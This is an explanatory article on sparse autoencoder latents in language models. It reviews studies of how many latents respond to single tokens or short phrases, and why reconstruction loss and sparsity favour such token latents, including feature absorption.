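# Token identity and input statistics as explanations of sparse autoencoder latents

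## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and what would it mean for one to encode only a token?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For each word in its input, a language model computes long vectors of numbers, called activations, which rarely have a clear meaning individually. An SAE rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry belongs to one hidden unit of the SAE, called a latent, and many latents fire on something a person can name. In a small language model, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences and the word "the" in mathematical prose. Researchers often interpret such latents as the concepts the model itself uses.

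Other latents look less impressive because they fire on one word, wherever it appears, and on almost nothing else. A latent that fires on every "bank" might represent a concept in the model, or it might only record which word the model has just read. To tell which, we need to know something about how that word gets into the activations and how long it stays there.

### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

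A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. An algorithm called byte-pair encoding usually builds this list from a sample of text before the model is trained, and it can split words in ways that look arbitrary. For example, Meta's Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). So a latent that responds to one token may be responding to only part of a word.

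The model's first step is a lookup. Each token has a row in a table, its embedding, and the model copies that row into a running vector for the token's position, the residual stream. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer then makes two additions to this vector. An attention sublayer adds information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward sublayer adds the result of a computation on this position alone:

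$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta_{\text{attention}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(0)} = E[\text{token}]$$

Engineers call the carrying-over of $h^{(\ell-1)}$ a skip connection. If one unrolls the equation down to the first layer, the stream at depth $L$ is a plain sum:

$$h^{(L)} = E[\text{token}] + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\Delta_{\text{attention}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}^{(\ell)}\right)$$

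The current token's embedding is a term of that sum at every depth. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) conclude that information in the stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. A layer can do this by adding the negative of what an earlier one wrote, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints of neurons that do so. The claim in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) that the additive form ensures preservation is therefore too strong.

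How much information about the token survives therefore has to be measured. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the current token from the residual stream of Llama-2-7b at each layer. At the last token of a name or multi-token word, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes stop identifying the token correctly within the early layers, as though a representation of the whole had replaced those of its tokens. They found no such drop in accuracy at other positions.

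In *TIDE*, Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) stress another limit: the model looks up the token's identity only once, at the input. They compared sentences that differ in a single word, such as "their" and "there", and found that the two residual vectors of a one-billion-parameter model stayed very close together through most of its layers. They argue that once intermediate layers have erased such a distinction, it cannot be recovered. That may be true in principle, but their measurements suggest that the distinction mostly survived here. The vectors move apart again in the last layers, though less so for numerals. When the text before the word is identical, this can only happen if some difference between the two tokens has survived.

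The token also contributes more than its embedding, because the model's layers process the token itself as well as its context. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, capture the whole contribution by running the model on only a start-of-text marker and the token, then reading the activation at the token's position. We call this vector the token component.

### The autoencoder

An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers from one fixed place in the model and passes it through $n$ latents, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

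$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first equation, the encoder, computes the dot product of the vector $x$ (minus a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$) with latent $j$'s row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and adds a learned bias. The activation function, ReLU, then turns any negative result into zero. The latent fires when $z_j$ is above zero, which happens when $x$ points far enough in the direction of its row. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each $z_j$ by column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the latent's decoder direction, and adds up the products to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The columns together are called the dictionary.

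Training adjusts all of these weights to lower a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a given reduction in that sum. Without the second term, an SAE with enough latents could just copy $x$, which would reveal nothing. Neither term refers to concepts or to how the model later uses $x$.

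The number people care about is L0, the average count of latents that fire at one token position. The penalty controls it only indirectly, and it also shrinks every active latent towards zero. Gao and colleagues therefore drop the penalty and use a TopK rule,

$$z = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\right)$$

which keeps the $k$ largest values, sets the rest to zero, and leaves reconstruction error as the only loss. L0 is then simply $k$.

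The expansion factor, $n/d$, measures the size of the dictionary relative to the input vector. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 256 on vectors of 512 numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a factor of 32 on Google's Gemma-2-2B, which gives 73,728 latents. Their L0 ranged from 80 to 320. At an L0 of 160, about one in 460 latents fires at any given position.

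The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \mathbb{E}[x] \rVert_2^2}$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average activation. Some papers instead report normalized mean squared error, which is 1 minus this value.

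### Why anyone expects latents to mean something

Neurons are the natural units to interpret in a neural network, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. SAEs are meant to address this problem. A possible cause of polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies superposition in very small networks, such as one that has to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features are often active together, the network keeps the two most important and drops the others. When the features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, it can store extra ones along overlapping directions because they seldom interfere with each other.

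If language models work this way, an activation is a sum $x = \sum_j a_j f_j$, where the $f_j$ are the model's own feature directions and most of the $a_j$ are zero. An SAE's reconstruction has the same form, with decoder directions in place of the $f_j$. Researchers hope that the best sparse reconstruction will use the same directions as the model. If it does, one could monitor a model for a given concept, or change its behaviour by strengthening or weakening that concept.

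The loss does not guarantee the match. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly, with one latent for each possible vector, and have no interesting structure. A milder version of this problem can also arise with a finite dictionary. Jaiswal and colleagues count 128,256 tokens in the Llama 3 vocabulary, and the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Llama-3-8B had 131,072 latents, enough for one per token.

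Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs recover the true directions in artificial data, where those directions were known. They made vectors of 100 numbers, each by adding up about 20 of 3,200 directions, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. In the simplest setting, three of the four SAE designs reached an explained variance of around 0.67 but recovered almost none of the true directions; one of the three came close to 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, which used the TopK rule, recovered 99.9%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data well whether or not it recovers the true directions. Nobody knows the true directions in real models, and Bricken and colleagues leave open whether a model is in some sense composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

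### Three latents and one sentence

In the sentence "The bank raised its mortgage rates after floods along the river bank pushed up insurance claims," one latent might fire on both occurrences of "bank" and nowhere else. Another might fire only on the second "bank", because it follows "river". A third might fire on nearly every word, even words unrelated to money such as "its", "after" and "floods", because the text before them is about money.

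The first is a token latent because the current token largely predicts when it fires. The other two are context latents because predicting when they fire also requires earlier tokens. A table of bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) would be enough to predict the "river bank" latent, but no short table covers the finance latent. Bricken and colleagues found latents across this range, and in one large dictionary more than a hundred responded mainly to "the", each in a different context.

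The encoder's arithmetic shows where the difference lies. Split the activation into its token component and the remainder, which is whatever the context has changed: $x = x_{\text{tok}} + x_{\text{ctx}}$. If $w_j$ is row $j$ of the encoder and $\beta_j$ collects the constants, latent $j$ fires when

$$w_j \cdot x_{\text{tok}} + w_j \cdot x_{\text{ctx}} + \beta_j > 0$$

Let $\beta_j$ be −1.5, with invented numbers for the rest. If "bank" contributes 2 through the first term and context contributes nothing, the latent fires on every "bank". If "bank" contributes 1 and a preceding "river" contributes 1 through the second term, it takes both to cross the threshold. And if a financial passage contributes 2 through the second term, the latent fires whatever the current token is. (Under the TopK rule the threshold moves with the other latents, but the split is the same.)

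### Three claims about a token latent

A researcher who dismisses a latent as "just a token detector" may mean that the current token predicts when it fires, that the latent would exist even if the model were untrained, or that the model doesn't use it. Each claim needs its own experiment, because evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

It is easiest to test whether a latent can be predicted from the token. Dooms and Wilhelm feed a model single tokens and short phrases without further context and record which latents fire, so they test only how latents respond to inputs. They suspect that the many latents they find this way reflect the statistics of the training text more than interesting behaviour inside the model, though they grant that it is unknown how important SAE latents are to the model's computation.

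To test whether latents depend on training, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in their model, which destroys what it learned but keeps the same numbers, and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of LaTeX or computer code, so not every latent that appears without training is a single-token latent. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this kind of control on much larger models. They conclude that high automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a written explanation predicts a latent's firing, do not prove that the latent reflects learned computation. They add that SAEs on trained models may still capture a great deal that random models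 lack.

A token latent can also reflect something the model learned in training. In their smaller dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found latents that fired on every instance of a token, such as the "P" that begins "Pattern". In larger dictionaries, many different latents fired on that "P", each in its own contexts and with its own effect on the model's predictions. Their explanation is that the model had learned a family of features, which the small dictionary combined into one latent. If they are right, that latent reflected learned features even though the token was enough to predict when it fired.

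SAE training doesn't take into account what the model does after the activation, so it can't show whether the model uses a latent. The direct test is to set the latent to zero and measure how the model's predictions change. When Bricken and colleagues did this to their Arabic-script latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. The path from latent to output was short and easy to trace because their model had only one layer, but it is longer and harder to trace in deeper models.

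There is good reason to think models use the identity of the current token. Elhage and colleagues describe a direct path by which the token's embedding reaches the output through the residual stream without passing through any layer. This path can contribute only bigram statistics, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack", and trained models seem to store such facts there. An untrained transformer also carries the token in its residual stream, so a latent for "Barack" might appear in both models but be useful only in the trained one.

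A latent's effect can also be hard to predict from what makes it fire. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) took the 20 tokens most aligned with each latent's decoder direction. They measured whether these tokens match the ones on which the latent fires, and whether amplifying the latent makes the model more likely to write them. Few latents in Gemma 2 scored high on both measures. One that fires on "primary" scored 0.82 on the first and practically zero on the second, but when they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the preceding word had been "primary". Later layers can evidently use that direction as information about the input. Such strong amplification does not show how much they depend on it in ordinary text. Testing that would require removing the latent where it fires naturally and measuring how much the model's predictions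 worsen.

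## How many latents respond to single tokens or short phrases?

The number depends heavily on the criteria used. Dooms and Wilhelm found that about 18,700 of the 24,576 latents in one dictionary fire on at least one token when the model reads that token by itself. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, applied much stricter criteria to the same dictionary and found one latent devoted to a single word.

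The dictionary belongs to RES-JB, a set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom published in 2024. The set covers the residual stream at each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Dooms and Wilhelm chose layer 8 because they expected complex behaviour to have arisen by that depth.

### The GPT-2 census

Dooms and Wilhelm tested every token in the vocabulary, each preceded only by a start-of-text marker, and found that 76% of the latents fired on at least one. This is a generous standard, because a latent that fires on an isolated "bank" may fire mostly on other things in real text. So they also checked whether the isolated tokens predict where a latent fires in longer prompts. The prediction held for 39% of these latents when only the token that had activated the latent most strongly counted as a match, and for 66% when any token that had activated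 it counted.

Both figures are shares of the 76%, according to a footnote in Dooms and Wilhelm's forum post. They are about 30% and 50% of the whole dictionary.

In the introduction to their paper, they also estimate that between 35% and 45% of latents reconstruct common unigrams and almost 70% reconstruct common bigrams. They don't explain how they arrived at these estimates, and neither follows from the figures above. The two percentages shouldn't be added together, because a latent for "the" will usually fire on "of the" as well.

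They also labelled the first 21 latents of the dictionary by hand:

| What the latent responds to | Latents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 9 | "Pier", "told", "With" |
| A group of tokens | 4 | numbers; "weeks", "months" and "years" |
| A group of tokens, with help from wider context | 1 | adjectives to do with fame |
| Pairs of tokens | 3 | the "s" in "20s"; whatever follows "sorry" |
| Pairs of tokens, with help from wider context | 1 | "due to" |
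| Wider context | 2 | separators and times |
| Unclear | 1 | |

The current token is enough to explain 13 of the 21 latents (62%), according to these labels. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the result supports the claim that token latents are common but doesn't show which of the percentages above is most accurate.

All these numbers are for small dictionaries trained on a 2019 model. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge 1,000 latents for Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, and found a high-level concept behind only 17.2%. The rest include both token latents and latents with no consistent pattern.

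### What the other 24% are

In their paper, Dooms and Wilhelm describe the remaining 24% as latents that no single token activates. In their forum post, they make the much stronger claim that these latents respond to no short n-gram. The paper's version fits the arithmetic, because a footnote in the post gives 76% as the share of latents that a single token activates, which leaves 24% that no single token activates.

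They also tested longer phrases, using the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. A "minority" of layer-8 latents responded to none of these sequences. They give no percentage, but it is presumably below 24%, because some latents that need more than one token will fire on a common pair such as "due to". They inspected the unresponsive latents by eye and found more interesting semantic behaviour in them.

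Even these latents do not all represent meaning. Gao and colleagues inspected the most frequently active latents in several SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small. The top two always tracked position. One fired more as the text went on, and the other fired more towards the beginning, though not at the first position. Another latent that recurred among the most active ones fired on repetitive sequences such as lists of dates. The census places every token straight after the start marker, so a latent that fires late in a text, or only on repetition, may not fire for any token. Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge this problem and also warn that a latent may seem to respond to many tokens only because it fires more at early positions.

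### Dictionary size

Bloom also published dictionaries of different sizes for layer 8. Dooms and Wilhelm counted, for each latent, how many isolated tokens pushed its activation above 5. Each latent in the small dictionaries responded to many tokens, because there was no room for more specific latents. Medium-sized dictionaries had latents for small groups of tokens, and the largest had latents for individual tokens. Within a dictionary, the most common tokens tend to have their own latents, while rarer tokens share one with others of similar meaning. RES-JB has about half as many latents as GPT-2 has tokens (50,257), so some tokens have to share.

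Larger dictionaries don't necessarily contain a larger proportion of token latents. In the discussion below their post, Dooms and Wilhelm describe training SAEs of several sizes and comparing the latents' directions with a learned version of each token's component. In the largest dictionary, with an expansion factor of 64, about 25% of latents had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.9 with one of these learned vectors (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). The share reached 66% in smaller dictionaries. One reason may be that the larger dictionaries had more dead latents, which never fire but still count towards the total.

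The number of latents that respond to single tokens or short phrases can grow even as their proportion falls. A quarter of the largest dictionary is about 12,300 latents, roughly as many as a dictionary with an expansion factor of 16 has in total. So a larger dictionary would contain more latents for individual words, as well as more latents of other kinds.

### A stricter count, layer by layer

Cho and colleagues wanted latents whose meaning is beyond dispute, so that they could compare what happens when they delete them from different SAEs. They looked at each latent's 20 strongest activations and set three conditions. The strongest activation, $v_1$, must stand clear of the second, $v_2$:

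$$\frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1} \geq 0.3$$

One word, ignoring differences such as capitalization, must account for at least 60% of the 20. The token must also begin a word, which rules out fragments such as "Ste", one of the nine single-token latents in the hand-labelled sample.

Across all 12 RES-JB dictionaries, 364 of 294,912 latents passed, or 0.12%. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide the count from all 12 layers by the size of one dictionary. Of the 364, 331 are in the first dictionary, at layer 0, and 17 are in the next. No later layer has more than four, and layer 8 has one.

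These counts depend heavily on the conditions. Cho and colleagues found that 12,847 latents passed when they relaxed the first two conditions and allowed fragments, but only 148 passed when they tightened those two and excluded fragments. The rule against fragments has the largest effect. With the other conditions at their standard values, it reduces the count from 4,227 to 364.

Bloom's SAEs read the residual stream just before each layer. At layer 0, before any attention, the stream contains only the token's embedding and a vector that marks its position, so any latent that fires there must depend only on the current token and its position. Yet only 331 of the 24,576 latents (1.3%) meet the criteria. The others must respond to groups of tokens, fragments, position, or one word without a large enough gap, though some may never fire. The strict count therefore includes only latents devoted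 to one whole word, a much smaller class than the latents whose firing can be predicted from the current token.

The decline with depth is more believable than the totals because other studies support it. Dooms and Wilhelm observed that single tokens mostly activate latents in early layers and token pairs mostly activate latents in later ones. Gao and colleagues found that explanations made of token patterns fit latents in early layers better.

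The number of single-token latents found in an SAE can depend heavily on the method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first method found almost none. Cho and colleagues attributed this to the SAEs having been converted from one activation function to another, which changed the distribution of their activations. They therefore used a second method, which ignores activations and selects latents whose decoder directions point much more towards one token's embedding than towards any other's. It found 2,872 latents across the 32 SAEs, one for each layer, with as many as 328 in a single SAE. All of them fired on the predicted token at least once in a sample of ordinary text.

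The second method can never select more than 1% of a layer's latents, because it keeps only those above the layer's 99th percentile for how far the best-matching token stands out. Cho and colleagues found that it selected between 0.92% and 0.99% in most of the SAE designs they tried at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and concluded that the activation function makes little difference there. But the cutoff would produce much the same figures even if the designs differed considerably.

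Latents that respond to a single token can still affect the model's output. In 178 of the 208 layers tested across several models, deleting single-token latents lowered the model's score for the matching token more than deleting comparable latents did.

### A token-selective cluster

Dooms and Wilhelm support their census by citing an appendix by Gao and colleagues, which they summarise as showing that about 25% of the latents in large SAEs fire more strongly for select tokens. Gao and colleagues compared the encoder directions of all the latents in an SAE and found two clusters with a fuzzy border. About a quarter of the latents lay mostly in a subspace with about a quarter of the dimensions, and these latents tended to activate on a narrow range of tokens.

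To put a number on that, they computed the share $p_{i,v}$ of latent $i$'s average squared activation that falls on each token $v$, and from it an effective number of tokens:

$$m_i = \exp\left(-\sum_v p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v}\right)$$

A latent that activates only on "bank" has $m_i = 1$, and one that activates equally on $k$ tokens has $m_i = k$. $m_i$ was below 100 for every latent in the smaller cluster and reached 1,000 for some in the larger cluster.

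The appendix thus confirms the cluster, but the figure of a quarter does not estimate how many latents are token latents. A latent can have an effective number of 90 and still belong to the smaller cluster. The measure also ignores context, so a latent for "the" in mathematical prose scores 1 even though the token is not enough to predict when it fires. A latent for every numeral in the vocabulary could score in the hundreds, even though the token alone predicts when it fires.

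### Thresholds and tokens out of context

The 76% in the GPT-2 census includes every latent that any of the 50,257 tokens activates, even if the activation is weak and accidental. If a latent has a one in 10,000 chance of firing slightly on each unrelated token, and those chances are independent, it will fire on at least one token in the vocabulary more than 99% of the time. Dooms and Wilhelm recommend a minimum activation for this reason. They show that stronger activations go with a closer match between the input vector and the latent's encoder row, so a weak activation probably means that the latent has not detected anything. But the minimum has no natural value, and a high one will discard latents that respond to a token reliably but weakly.

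Testing tokens in isolation also misses latents that need a little context to fire. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case from a Gemma dictionary in *From Input to Output*. One latent fired on none of the 255,994 tokens they tested directly after the start marker, but it fired on 39 when they put the word "Despite" before the token. Testing only isolated tokens would correctly classify this latent as needing context, but wouldn't show that one word is enough.

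Liu and colleagues also measured how much isolated tokens reveal about latents in general. They had a language model describe 100 latents from Gemma-2-2B, then scored each description by whether the latent fired on new prompts that fitted it and not on near misses. The initial descriptions scored 72.7% when based on isolated tokens and 82.1% when based on real passages. After an automated agent that could try tokens in other contexts revised the descriptions, the gap narrowed to 88.5% against 91.4%. Isolated tokens are evidently informative about many latents, though less so than ordinary text.

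Inserting tokens into real passages avoids the artificial setting. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with latents that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, taking the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each latent, they took a few of the tokens that activate it most strongly and inserted them into passages that contain no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination. They tried several kinds of insertion, including pairs, triples and tokens with their usual preceding words, and classified each latent by whichever had the largest effect, so the range covers short phrases as well as single tokens. The range also applies only to latents selected for their association with reasoning, and responding to recurring words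 such as "wait" is one of the easiest ways for a latent to meet that criterion.

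## Why does training an autoencoder favour token latents?

Dooms and Wilhelm argue that token latents are an efficient way to lower an SAE's average reconstruction error, even though nothing in its loss refers to tokens. The current token determines much of a typical activation, and a small number of tokens and phrases make up much of any text.

### How much of an activation comes from the token

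Dooms and Wilhelm ran about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens through GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2B models and took the residual stream at the last position. They compared each vector with the token component of the last token (its activation without any context). They report a consistently strong cosine similarity at every layer, but they show the values only in a plot, without giving numbers.

Cosine similarity translates directly into squared error. Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 in the direction of the token component, and $\theta$ the angle between it and the activation $x$. The best multiple of $u$ then leaves an error of

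$$\lVert x - (x \cdot u)\,u \rVert^2 = (1 - \cos^2\theta)\,\lVert x \rVert^2$$

A similarity of 0.7 therefore means that the token's direction explains 49% of the squared length, and a similarity of 0.5 means 25%.

These similarities can be high simply because transformer activations have a few dimensions with very large values, which can make any two activations look alike. Dooms and Wilhelm also compared each activation with the token components of the whole vocabulary and checked which was nearest. In every layer of every model, the nearest one belonged to the true last token more than 20% of the time, counting variants that differ only in capitalization or spacing as matches. A random guess would be right about once in 50,000 tries for GPT-2, and less often for Gemma. Large values common to all activations can't explain this result, because they wouldn't favour the right token.

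Even at 20%, another token was often nearer. One reason is that a token in isolation only imperfectly predicts what the same token contributes in running text. In the discussion below their post, Dooms and Wilhelm report that isolated tokens identified the exact last token in 35% to 77% of cases in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2 small, compared with 88% to 98% for the vectors that a tokenized SAE learns for each token.

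When Dooms and Wilhelm cut GPT-2 small's input down to the last few tokens, the activations became more similar to those from the full input with each token they kept. Three tokens were generally enough for a good approximation throughout the network, but only as measured by squared error. Dooms and Wilhelm note that such approximations don't predict the next token nearly as well, so some of what the approximations miss is small in magnitude but important to the model.

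Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much of the variation between activations is predictable from the word alone. They collected occurrences of English words that serve as both noun and verb, such as "walk", or as both subject and object. At the deepest layer of six models, the word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation, and 56% to 72% was specific to the context. The rest came from the word's grammatical class and from how each word behaves in each class. They subtracted the average activation and rescaled every dimension, so a few huge values can't inflate these figures.

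The sample has 78 words for the noun and verb comparison and 49 for the other, with no punctuation and no words like "the". One would also expect the word's share to be low in the deepest layer, since *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that a word's identity is strongly encoded in early layers and harder to read off in later ones. The share also depends on model size. For the noun and verb words, it was 22% in the smallest of the three Pythia models and 19% in the largest.

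Context looks even more important in *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which approximated each activation as a weighted sum of the activations before it in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, this explained up to 80% of the variance. The token itself could still explain more than 20%, because the earlier text often contains the same token or similar ones.

Context may well account for more of an activation than the token does. But the token's contribution points in roughly the same direction every time the token appears, so a single latent can capture most of it. Context varies so much that capturing its contribution would take a great many latents.

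### How often each token appears

Some short phrases are much more common than others. Dooms and Wilhelm found about 2,000 n-grams in OpenWebText that an SAE could be exposed to more than a million times as often as an arbitrary n-gram.

They point out that every training text also produces activations for its own opening fragments. Because attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, a text that opens "The bank raised" yields one activation that depends only on "The", another that depends on "The bank", and so on. But this can't be the main source of the imbalance, because they trained their own SAEs on texts of 256 tokens, in which only one position comes straight after the start marker. The imbalance matters mostly because a "the" in the middle of a passage produces a vector similar to that of an isolated "the", so millions of occurrences push the SAE's weights in much the same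 direction.

If frequency matters in this way, an SAE should reconstruct common tokens more accurately than rare ones. Dooms and Wilhelm checked this in the RES-JB dictionaries for layers 5, 8 and 11 of GPT-2 small. Reconstruction error on isolated tokens fell as their frequency in OpenWebText rose, and common tokens also activated fewer latents. The trend was the same but weaker for bigrams. One explanation they offer is that common bigrams consist of common tokens, whose directions the dictionary already covers.

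The link between how common a token is and how easily the SAE reconstructs it is only a correlation. Common tokens might be easier to reconstruct for some other reason, for example because their vectors in the model are simpler. Training an SAE on text with the token frequencies evened out would show whether frequency is the cause.

### When a latent is worth having

An invented example shows how length and frequency combine. Suppose that all activations have a squared length of 1. If a latent fires at a fraction $f$ of positions and explains a share $s$ of the squared length there, it lowers the average error by roughly

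$$\text{gain} \approx f \times s$$

If a token has a frequency of 0.0001 and its direction explains 49% of the squared length, its latent gains 0.000049. A latent for some kind of context might fire ten times as often, at a frequency of 0.001, but explain only 5%. It would gain almost the same amount, 0.00005.

Sparsity breaks the tie. Under a TopK rule, the context latent uses up one of the $k$ available places at ten times as many positions for the same total gain. With the older penalty on activations, one can work out the cost exactly. The latent's best activation is $\sqrt{s} - \lambda/2$, if that is positive, and the gain after paying the penalty is

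$$f \times \left(\sqrt{s} - \lambda/2\right)^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.3$, the token latent keeps about 60% of its gain and the context latent only about 11%. The table gives both versions of the gain, in millionths, for these two latents and four others.

| Invented latent | Frequency | Share explained | Gain | Gain after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary token | 0.0001 | 49% | 49 | 30 |
| The same token in a deeper layer | 0.0001 | 25% | 25 | 12 |
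| Rare token | 0.00001 | 49% | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Very common token | 0.05 | 49% | 24,500 | 15,100 |
| Narrow context | 0.001 | 5% | 50 | 5.4 |
| Broad context | 0.01 | 5% | 500 | 54 |

If the dictionary has room for only a few latents, they go first to the very common token and the broad context. A latent for the rare token gains less than any of the others. But if ten rare tokens of similar meaning share a latent that explains 36% of each, that latent gains 36 millionths before the penalty, more than seven times as much as a latent for one of them alone. This fits the sharing that Dooms and Wilhelm observed among rarer tokens in GPT-2. The second row also fits the decline of single-token latents with depth.

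In real training, the gains from different latents don't add up, because each latent can only explain what the others have left unexplained. If a latent for all numerals already explains 40 of the 49 percentage points for "7", a separate latent for "7" can add only nine.

Activations also differ in length, and one that is twice as long counts four times as much in the squared error. *Size Doesn't Matter* describes a related problem with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps the largest latent activations across a batch of positions. Long vectors raise the activations of all latents, so more of their latents are kept, whatever the vectors' content. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one direction holds between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but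 missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Squared error favours long and frequent activations, whether or not they have anything to do with tokens.

### Feature absorption

The pressure towards sparsity also changes what a token latent contains. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this by giving Gemma-2-2B a word and asking for its first letter. They trained a linear probe to detect each letter in the model's activations, then looked for the latent that best matched each probe in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind.

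In one of the layer-3 dictionaries, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it fires on, is 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

That latent also carries information about the first letter. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When Chanin and colleagues deleted latent 1085, the model's preference for the letter S fell far more than when they deleted any other latent. When they first removed the S direction from latent 1085, deleting the rest of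 it had no significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because the latent for "short" supplies some of the information that the more general S latent would otherwise supply.

Their proof that sparsity favours absorption is short. Let $f_1$ stand for "starts with S" and $f_2$ for "short", as perpendicular vectors of length 1. Since "short" always starts with S, its activation is $f_1 + f_2$. The obvious dictionary has a latent for each, and both fire at strength 1. Now move a fraction $\delta$ of the S direction into the "short" latent, so that its decoder direction becomes $f_2 + \delta f_1$, and adjust the S latent's encoder so that it fires at only $1 - \delta$ on "short". The reconstruction is still perfect:

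$$(1 - \delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

But the average sum of activations is now

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability of "short" and $p_{10}$ that of any other S-word. The sum is smallest at $\delta = 1$, when the S latent doesn't fire on "short" at all. The proof lets the new decoder direction grow longer, which many SAEs don't allow. If one holds it at length 1, the "short" latent has to fire at $\sqrt{2}$, but the sum for "short" still falls from 2 to about 1.41.

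Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only alongside another. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real models, including Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it.

Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention has copied the letter to a later position. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses a measure that counts partial absorption, and applies it to families of concepts as well as first letters.

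A word's first letter depends only on the word, so the S latent is itself predictable from the current token. The experiments therefore don't show a token latent absorbing part of a context latent, but the same argument suggests that this could happen. "Mortgage" nearly always appears in passages about money. An SAE could use one fewer active latent on that word if it built the finance direction into its "mortgage" latent and left the finance latent inactive. In the artificial data, Chanin and colleagues still saw partial absorption when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so the link needn't be perfect. A latent that fires only on "mortgage" could then carry topic information that the model uses, even though the token predicts exactly when it fires.

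### Shallow models or a shallow method?

Token latents may be abundant because SAEs favour the shallow part of richer representations, or because language models represent little beyond words and local patterns. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, find the first explanation more plausible, and blame the way SAEs treat each position as unrelated to its neighbours. Lubana and colleagues make the same criticism in mathematical terms. The loss is a sum over separate positions, so a latent that stays active through a whole passage about finance reduces the loss only through its contribution at each position.

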